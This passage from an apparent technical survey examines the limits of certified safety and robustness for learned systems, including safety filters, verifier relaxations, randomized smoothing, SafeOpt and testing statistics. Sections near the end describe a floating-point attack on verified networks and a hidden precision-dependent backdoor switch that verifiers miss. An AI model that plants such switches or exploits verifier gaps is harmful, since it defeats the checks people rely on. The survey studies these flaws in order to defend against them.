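The main drawback of the strict methods is how much engineers must know about the machine before learning starts. The proof by Yun and colleagues assumes that they know its dynamics exactly and that no random disturbances, such as wind, occur. Other methods allow for errors within stated bounds, but wider bounds make the safe set smaller. If the car's brakes deliver somewhere between 3 and 5 m/s², the filter has to use 3, which increases the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 40 to 67 meters. Poor knowledge of the machine therefore reduces performance even when the filter uses that knowledge as well as possible. The filter also needs an estimate of the current state that is accurate to within stated bounds, so the proof depends on the cameras and other sensors as well.

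Every filter has to start from a safe state. Yun and colleagues, for example, accepted only starting states from which the backup policy could reach the base set. Hovering and standing still are convenient base sets because engineers can analyze them easily, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it needs something like a holding pattern.

The number of state variables is less of an obstacle than it used to be. With a backup policy, the heaviest part of the computation grows roughly with the cube of that number, instead of exponentially as on a grid. Ten variables are still few for a robot with many joints, and a machine with more variables also needs a backup policy that works in more situations. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues handled much larger sensor inputs, but it could run its trial simulations in the same simulator that stood in for the real world.

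Some of the training in these experiments also happens before exploration is safe. Yun and colleagues' backup policy can reach unsafe states while it is still learning, and their quadrotor policy started from one that had learned to fly the loop without any safety mechanism. Unsafe trials do no harm in a simulator, but a learner on physical hardware would need a finished filter before its first trial. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues tested their methods on hardware. Krasowski and colleagues found few real-world applications in their survey, although one of the methods they cover has run on a small physical race car.

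Constrained-cost methods need no model because the agent learns what is dangerous by encountering it. Without a model good enough for a filter, the choice is between these methods and probabilistic ones like SafeOpt, which starts with options known to be safe and tries new ones only when a statistical model predicts that they are very probably safe.

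## Is the performance cost unavoidable, and what would reduce it?

Part of the performance loss is unavoidable. When the records contain too little about an action, no method, certified or not, can guarantee a good result from it. But for image classifiers, no known theorem shows that a large loss is unavoidable, and more training images and larger networks have already removed much of the loss at small radii.

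The cost has three sources:

- Loose bounds make a proof cover cases that cannot occur. Interval bound propagation (IBP) did this when it combined an input of 0.5 with the same input at 0.7.
- Missing information forces a proof to hold for every world that fits the data. A treatment with four recoveries in four records gets a lower bound of 0.285, even if it always works.
- Restricted classes leave out good networks or policies because the proof cannot handle them.

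### Bounds that include impossible cases

Most verifiers use a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values a layer can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains every point on the line between any two of its points. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example where this makes the verifier's bound too loose. A layer's output (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output that can occur. The relaxation includes (1, 1), where the result is 0, so the verifier cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

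Researchers already knew that relaxations that treat each neuron separately cannot be exact for all networks. Mao and colleagues proved that relaxations that treat neurons jointly have the same limit, even when they combine any number of neurons across any fixed number of layers. For some networks, the error is arbitrarily large. A verifier can avoid this limit by adding neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but make it easier to bound, or by splitting the input region into pieces and bounding each piece separately.

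Joint treatment is also slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes treating only a small group of neurons jointly, those whose separate bounds seem loosest. But according to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier of any kind can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

These results concern the worst possible network, but certified training can choose one that is easy to verify. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, therefore asked which tasks can be solved by a network that intervals can verify. They placed points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels, so the largest possible robust radius is 1. Intervals cannot prove a radius of α for any one-hidden-layer network that correctly classifies ⌈2/α⌉ +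 5 such points. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make the proof impossible. This holds even though one-hidden-layer networks can be robust on these points.

The limit is much weaker for networks with more layers. Three points are enough to make interval verification fail at any depth, but only if the proof must cover every radius up to the maximum. An earlier theorem showed that networks verified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Suitable deep networks therefore exist for any radius below the maximum, although training may not find them.

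### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training often fails to find good networks when the bounds are tight. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same network on handwritten digits with several relaxations, at a radius of 0.3. Intervals, the loosest, gave 86.8% certified accuracy. A slightly tighter relaxation gave 83.7%, and CROWN, the tightest, gave 70.2%. Yet they proved that with perfect optimization, a strictly tighter relaxation can never do worse, so the lower accuracy must come from the training process.

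A network with one neuron shows how this happens. Its output is max(0, x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the weight to train. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when w is zero or slightly negative, but it equals w when w is positive. At w = 0.1, the bound is only 0.1. Training follows the bound's slope and increases w, even though lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1.

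In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out such jumps. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with the tight relaxation from 90.0% to 91.9%. Training with intervals reached 91.2% without smoothing and 90.5% with it. Once smoothing made the tighter relaxation usable in training, it beat the best interval result, but by only 0.7 percentage points.

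### When the proof must allow for every possibility

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's vote shares to compute its certificate, so the certificate must hold even for the most fragile network with those shares. The method works well in the ℓ2 norm but poorly in the ℓ∞ norm. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the ℓ∞ radius as the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of color values.

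For a typical ImageNet input, √d is about 388, so a certificate for 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm needs an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so σ must be at least 3.2. Noise with that standard deviation, more than three times the full range from black to white, makes any image unrecognizable.

Other kinds of noise do not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to any noise distribution that must work for every underlying classifier. A proof that uses more than the vote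 shares could do better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) mentions one that computes further statistics of the classifier, but it is 100 times slower.

The ℓ2 case is less severe than it may seem because, for Gaussian noise, the upper limit on the radius stays near 5σ as images grow. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes from the factor 5/√d in this limit that the radius shrinks, but the other factor in the formula grows roughly like σ√d.

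In offline reinforcement learning, the information really is missing. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of the theory, presents two lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Both assume that the learner's function class can represent every policy's value exactly.

In the first, by Wang and colleagues, values are weighted sums of d known features, and the data cover every direction in the feature space. These conditions would be enough for ordinary prediction. But over H decisions, some problems require on the order of (d/2)^H samples, because errors in the value estimates can multiply at every step. With 20 features and ten decisions, that is around ten billion samples.

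Foster and colleagues assume much better coverage, in which no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The number of samples needed can still grow with the cube root of the number of states, because the data may include situations that never arise in operation. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot with some records from a shelf it could never reach by itself. The learner cannot distinguish such records from relevant ones, and they distort its estimates.

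Recording complete runs of a real policy removes this problem. The number of runs needed is then at most about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms, where C measures coverage, H is the number of decisions, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted loss. This no longer grows exponentially, but for C = 2, H = 10, d = 10 and a permitted loss of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula still gives 1.6 trillion runs.

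These lower bounds apply to heuristics as well. A heuristic can do well on real tasks because most of them are not worst cases, but nobody can guarantee this in advance from the stated assumptions alone. The certified method performs worse here mainly because it has to provide a guarantee. A stronger guarantee requires more data in the right places or assumptions that exclude the bad cases.

### Networks that the proof rules out

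The design of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoids most of the looseness but excludes many useful layers. The tightest versions use layers that preserve distances exactly. This severely limits convolution, the standard image operation that computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby ones. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that if a convolution handles one channel at a time, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so it cannot blur or detect edges. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts and gets its flexibility from mixing the channels between shifts.

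Attention, the central operation of transformers, is also hard to certify. It multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs get larger. For images, bounded pixel values keep the sensitivity finite, but it may still be far too high for a useful certificate. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The best heuristic on CIFAR-10, the large network by Wu and colleagues, is a transformer.

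### The argument that nothing has to be lost

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and cheap certification are compatible in principle. They assume that any two inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. For cats and dogs, a simple score then achieves all three:

F(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat)

A positive score means "cat". When x moves, its distances to the nearest cat and the nearest dog each change by no more than x moved, so F also changes by no more than that. A cat photograph is at distance 0 from the nearest cat and at least 2ε from the nearest dog. Its score is therefore at least ε, and no change smaller than ε can make it negative. Every cat and dog gets the correct label, and the size of the score guarantees how far a photograph can change before its label does. Mangal and colleagues rely on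 a more general 2023 result that such a function exists for any data separated in this way.

They also respond to a well-known model in which robustness and accuracy do conflict. In that model the classes overlap, so a tiny perturbation can change an input's correct label, and robustness would be the wrong goal.

The argument shows that certification does not by itself force a loss on well-separated data, but it is weaker evidence about networks that anyone can train. The "nearest dog" in the formula is the nearest of all possible dog photographs, and a training set contains only some of them. With only the training photographs, F becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier on raw pixels, which is perfect on the training set and poor on new photographs.

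A network must also be large enough to represent F. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more capacity than representing a boundary that is robust but hard to certify, and that F may be hard to learn even if it exists. Their assumption that the classes are separated is plausible but also uncertain. They cite supporting measurements on standard data sets, but adding photographs to a data set can reduce the distance between the closest cat and dog and can never increase it. Measurements on a finite data set therefore tend to overestimate how far apart the classes are.

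If the argument is right, more data and more capacity should reduce the performance lost to certification. In practice both do, but how much they help depends heavily on the norm and radius.

### More images and larger networks

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data of four certified architectures. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 5.28 points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best result was 41.8%, slightly above SortNet's 40.4%. Wu and colleagues' heuristic gained about 17 points from synthetic images.

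The extra images mostly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, and one million worked about as well as ten million. A network with 41.8% certified accuracy on test images therefore does almost as badly on the images it was trained on. At this radius, the remaining problem is a limit on what the network can represent or what training can find, so more images of the same kind will not solve it.

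Progress has been faster in the ℓ2 norm. The table shows CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for their own network and for BRONet, which Lai and colleagues designed.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
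| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Synthetic images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy at the largest radius by 12 points. Without synthetic images, enlarging LipNeXt raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfitted the small data set. With synthetic images, doubling LipNeXt's size improved every figure, with gains ranging from 4.5 points for clean accuracy down to 0.9 points for certified accuracy at 108/255.

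The best LipNeXt network is only about four points behind Wu and colleagues' ℓ2 heuristic in clean accuracy (92.7% vs. 97.0%), but the gap in robustness is still wide. The heuristic keeps 86.1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at 0.42. Some of that 30-point difference may be robustness that LipNeXt has but its certificates don't cover.

Some of the gain from synthetic images may come from outside data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which describes how researchers made the images for LipNeXt, trained the generator only on the benchmark's own training set. But it then discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million other photographs, rated least convincing.

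On ImageNet, larger networks have higher certified accuracy at large radii. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an older network with 51 million. In a test on 400 of the 1,000 classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of leveling off. Adding layers stopped helping after 64. At the smaller radius of 36/255, the two-billion-weight network reached 41.2%, but BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million weights and synthetic images.

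Training a classifier on synthetic images does not undermine its certificate, because the proof is about the finished network and the test uses real photographs. Adding synthetic records would not work for a certificate in offline reinforcement learning, because that proof is about the records themselves. If a model generated the records, the proof would apply only to that model. Larger networks don't make up for missing records either.

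### Getting more from the same records

A proof can require fewer records if its confidence bound uses how much the results vary as well as their possible range. Suppose 10,000 records give results between 0 and 1, with an observed standard deviation of 0.05. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, gives a margin of 0.0122. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the observed variance, gives 0.0022. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 300,000 records to give the same margin. With only 100 records and the same standard deviation, the two margins are 0.122 and 0.100, so the advantage almost disappears when data are scarce.

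For importance sampling, the reduction can be much larger. Jiang and Xie use the fact that the variance of the weights grows only in proportion to their range. Suppose the new policy can be up to twice as likely as the baseline to choose any action, over 20 decisions. A bound based on the range alone requires a number of runs proportional to 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. The variance-based bound reduces this to 2²⁰, about one million, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

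The tighter proof by Wienhöft and colleagues also cut the data requirement on Wet Chicken by more than 40%. All these savings come from tightening bounds that were looser than the data required. No formula can estimate the effect of an action that nobody has recorded, and better statistics do not enlarge the class of policies that a proof can handle.

### Proving less

Engineers can leave the learned policy unproved and certify only a small component around it, such as a safety filter. In theory, a perfect filter lets the system perform as well in the long run as the best safe policy. For the quadrotor under a ceiling, a learned backup policy more than halved the position error without weakening the proof. Filtering also reduces the performance lost by restricting the policy, because the task policy can be any network. But it can't make up for missing knowledge of the machine, and it doesn't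 transfer easily to image classification, where no small component can check whether a photograph shows a cat.

A weaker property is easier to prove. Reducing the ℓ2 radius from 108/255 to 36/255 raises the certified accuracy of the largest LipNeXt network in the table from 55.8% to 81.7% without retraining. Whether this helps depends on which attacks matter to the user. In control, a user may accept a limit on average loss, as in Prinster and colleagues' method, instead of forbidding every violation.

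A classifier can also certify each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the certificate fails. Mangal and colleagues show that an attacker limited to radius ε then cannot change any answer the system gives, but can still make it decline. Preventing that requires a certified radius of 2ε around the original image, so that ε remains after the attack. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 68.6% of test images at 72/255, so at least that share would get a correct, certified answer under any attack within 36/255. A person or a slower system could handle the images it declines. The network can still certify a wrong answer if it is confidently wrong about the original image, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

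### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write machine-checked software proofs in large numbers, which reduces the human labor needed for certification. Small components benefit most, such as the code of a safety filter or the controller that keeps a quadrotor hovering. A robustness proof for a neural network consists mostly of computation, and the worst-case limits on computing time apply to AI verifiers too. An AI may still find tighter relaxations or better ways to split the input region. At 8/255, however, the AD-CERT results suggest that a better verifier could gain almost nothing.

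Making proofs easier to produce does not supply the facts they depend on either. An AI can prove that a car will stop in time if its brakes are as strong as the engineers assume, but someone still has to measure how strong the brakes are.

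## Do the guarantees survive implementation and deployment?

Safety guarantees often do not survive implementation and deployment. A proof assumes particular constants, arithmetic and threats, and a deployed system can differ in any of these. SafeOpt, a popular method for tuning machines, has a valid safety proof, but the versions people run replace a crucial constant with a rule of thumb. In simulated tests on 100 functions, this led to unsafe trials in 4% of runs on average, and in 29% on the worst function.

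### How SafeOpt decides what is safe

SafeOpt (2015) looks for the best settings of a machine by trying them out, and no trial may perform worse than a threshold h. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. The search starts from at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting x an expected performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The confidence interval for the true performance is

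μ(x) ± β·σ(x)

and SafeOpt tries a setting only if its lower limit is at least h. Suppose h is 5 and the model predicts 8 for some setting, with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 2 the lower limit is 6 and the setting passes, but at β = 4 the limit is 4 and it fails. (The original version takes the lower limit at a nearby safe setting and subtracts the most that performance could drop in between.)

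The safety proof needs intervals that contain the true performance at all settings and all steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. One valid choice is

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ)·√( 2·ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

The second term allows for measurement noise. R is a limit on how large the noise tends to be, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and the matrix K describes how similar the tried settings are to one another. Users can compute this term once they have R.

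The difficulty is ‖f‖, the norm of the true performance function f. The norm is greater when f has larger or more abrupt ups and downs, relative to how similar the model takes different settings to be. Engineers could compute it exactly only if they knew f everywhere, including at settings too dangerous to try, and then they would not need SafeOpt.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let a user calculate an upper limit from what they could realistically know about a machine. Every implementation they knew of instead set β by a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. If the norm is 10, the formula gives a β above 10, so the intervals at β = 2 are less than a fifth as wide as the proof requires.

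### The test with 2,862 unsafe runs

To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first checked the intervals alone, using 10,000 noisy data sets per function and β = 2. On average, the true function fell outside the intervals at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, but this rate varied widely between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt on one of these functions. The safety threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, so some settings were safe and others were not. They gave SafeOpt a limit on the function's slope that was 10% above the steepest slope they had found on a fine grid. Each of 10,000 runs started at a random safe setting and had its own random measurement noise. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs.

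That function was the worst of the 100. The table gives results for all 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs each. Final performance measures how far the chosen setting gets from the safety threshold toward the function's maximum. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO as the replacement.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
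|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, formula with norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe in every run, but 30% of runs never got started and final performance was six points lower than at β = 2. A user who doesn't know the norm and guesses high to be careful does even worse. The certified version did not produce SafeOpt's published successes on real machines, so those successes are evidence for a cautious heuristic.

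Even with a correct norm, the safety guarantee can fail if the rest of the model is wrong. In another test, the model was set up as if performance stayed similar over distances four times as long as it really does. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is far above the 1% that δ was supposed to allow.

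### A limit on slope instead of a norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) uses the statistical model to search but not to judge safety. The user supplies L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance between settings, and E, the largest possible measurement error. After a trial at x with measured performance y, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

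Suppose a trial at x measures 8, E is 0.5, L is 2 and h is 5. The true performance at x is then at least 7.5. It can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 1.25 units of x is safe. This is essentially the whole proof, and the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. β affects only which of the safe settings LoSBO tries next, so users can tune it freely.

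The table probably overstates LoSBO's final performance, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, as they had for SafeOpt. A real user would have to choose a larger, more cautious value, and doubling L halves the distance around each trial that the method can treat as safe. The comparison also used noise with a fixed maximum, whereas engineers often assume normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. The proof covers only safety, so LoSBO might stay safe and still miss the best setting.

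The advantage is that engineers can reason about a slope. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that LoSBO's L is about as hard to find as the norm. One of their examples is a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the system settles down, but at a = 1.0001 its state grows about 22,000-fold in 100,000 steps. Performance can therefore drop most steeply at the edge of the safe region, and an L large enough to cover that drop would leave LoSBO almost no room to explore.

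### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements alone can prove only that the norm is at least a certain size. No matter how many settings an engineer tries, the function could have a narrow dip between two of them, and a deep enough dip can make the norm arbitrarily large. Every method that estimates an upper limit therefore has to assume something about the unmeasured parts of the function.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and computes their norms. Its estimate of the unknown function's norm is at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random functions vary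 too little.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues uses a high-ranking norm instead of the average. With their settings, it generates 1,000 random functions and takes roughly the 80th-highest norm, or a higher one if a neural network's rough estimate requires it. With 99% confidence, the result is large enough with probability at least 90%. The confidence intervals have their own 1% chance of failure, so the final guarantee is that a whole run stays safe with probability at least 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. That guarantee is weak for a machine that must not crash.

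In practice the method did better than its guarantee. It underestimated the norm for only two of 200 artificial functions, and it tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the real distribution, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the true function. The 200 test functions came from a similar random generator, which makes them a poor test of this assumption. Still, unlike a norm guessed in advance, the estimate can change as measurements come in.

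The newest attempt, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), measures the function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the smoothest function through the measurements rises with each grid and then levels off. For sufficiently smooth functions, a theorem describes how fast it levels off, so one can fit a curve and extrapolate to the final value. Wenzel and colleagues call the procedure "to some extent heuristic" because the theorem is about infinitely fine grids and the computation has to stop at a finite one.

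The estimates are very accurate on test functions, though not quite as safe as the paper states. It reports that the estimated upper limit was never below the true norm, but for one sine wave its results list a limit of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880. A larger obstacle is that the method needs noise-free measurements over the whole range of settings, and every setting must be safe to test. This is realistic when engineers want to replace an existing software controller with a faster approximation, but not when they are tuning a physical machine. The grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs. The tests with two inputs used up to 81 × 81 = 6,561 points, and four inputs at the same spacing would need 43 million.

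### What a robustness certificate leaves open

A robustness certificate for an image classifier doesn't depend on an unknown norm, but users may think it proves more than it does. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. In their first theorem, they state that a certificate of size ε can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input.

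One example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives "cat" a probability of 75%. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies every image as a cat with a radius of 0.34. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, so all of the classifier's predictions on that test set are certified but only 10% are correct.

Research papers avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions and so gives this classifier 10%. But calculating it requires the true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. If an attacker changes a cat photograph by more than its certified radius, the result may lie well inside the "dog" region, in which case the system reports "dog" with a valid certificate.

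Mangal and colleagues showed that an attacker limited to changes of size ε cannot alter an answer that the system certifies at radius ε, so the theorem does not make certificates useless. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but object that real attackers need not stay within that limit.

An attacker can also exploit the choice of norm, which is the subject of their second theorem. A certificate for 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm does not cover an image in which a single color value moves by 9 steps, even if all the others stay the same. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers a uniform change of only about 2.3 steps per color value. Small rotations and shifts usually fall outside both, because they can change many pixels by large amounts even when the picture looks the same to a person. Neither kind of certificate covers backdoors planted during training or theft of the model.

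Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other protections, and that certificates may then offer "more security theater than actual security". This is plausible, but they provide no study of how users interpret such claims. They also warn that attackers can learn from a published radius where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

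Supporters of certificates can reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement and was never meant as a full defense. A classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is faulty whatever else an attacker might do, and a proof that rules out this fault is worth having. Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection improves security, but criticize how researchers present it. The disagreement is then mostly about wording, except where money is limited. A company that gives up clean accuracy or cuts its monitoring to get a certificate may end up less secure if its attackers use rotated images instead of noise.

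### When the verifier is wrong

Even the narrow claim that a prediction is stable depends on software. Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit this difference. They darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just prove it robust, and found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Then they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per color value until rounding errors altered the label, even though the verifier had proved that no permitted change could do so.

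This attack works only on inputs at the very edge of what can be proved. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a dishonest supplier can do much more. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. They used such a neuron as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was 98.11% accurate with the switch off and 0.11% accurate with it on.

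None of the eight verifiers tested reliably detected a switch set for a numerical precision other than the verifier's own. Other switches responded to the order in which the computer adds numbers. Every verifier detected one that made the network fail on a graphics processor when it processed images one at a time, but not in batches of ten. All of them missed a harder version, though it did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested.

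Rounding is a small risk for a network that its owner trained honestly, and a verifier can account for it by requiring a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. If the network comes from an untrusted source, however, a certificate gives little assurance unless the verifier models the precision and the order of operations on the machine that will run it. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as another option.

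Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2023 edition of the yearly verification contest, a program called Marabou reported proving every property in one benchmark. The organizers later found that a problem with an external solver had made the result unsound. No other program had found a counterexample, so the benchmark results alone could not reveal the error.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for such errors in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, which left 206 counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. A verifier that declares one of these cases robust must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The contest has since added a version of the test at the suggestion of the α,β-CROWN team (*The 6th International Verification of Neural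 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Passing the test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because it covers only the kinds of network that Zhou and colleagues included. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write out each proof so that a separate program can check it, but so far this works only for particular verifiers.

### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

- Does the running software use the constants from the theorem? A SafeOpt program with β = 2 does not.
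- Where did each assumed value come from, and who checked it? This applies to norms, slope limits and noise limits, and to the machine dynamics that a safety filter relies on.
- Does the proved property rule out the failure that matters? A limit on pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated photograph, and a stable label may still be wrong.
- How often may the guarantee fail, and is that per input, per run or per data set?
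- Does the proof cover the exact network, number format and hardware in use?
- Has anyone independent checked the proof and the verifier? The error in Soft-SPIBB's proof went unnoticed for about three years.

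## What does going without a certificate leave exposed?

Without a certificate, users depend on tests, which can rule out common failures but not very rare ones. Three thousand trials without a failure can show that random failures occur less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion such trials, or about 95 years at one trial per second. These trials are much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker, who looks for inputs that the tests missed.

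### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject a failure rate at 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

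p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a system that completes n episodes without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor stayed below its ceiling in 10,000 test flights. Without the proof, we could conclude from those flights only that it crosses the ceiling in fewer than 3 flights out of 10,000, with the same confidence.

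The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, and that nobody changes the system. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after every repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

### Machines that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into this limit long before machine learning was common. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. By the rule of three, they would need about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

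Large fleets make such extreme-sounding requirements reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

An observer whose only evidence is that a system has run for t hours without failure should expect it to survive another s hours with probability t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%.

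Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, and the rest can take extremely long to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

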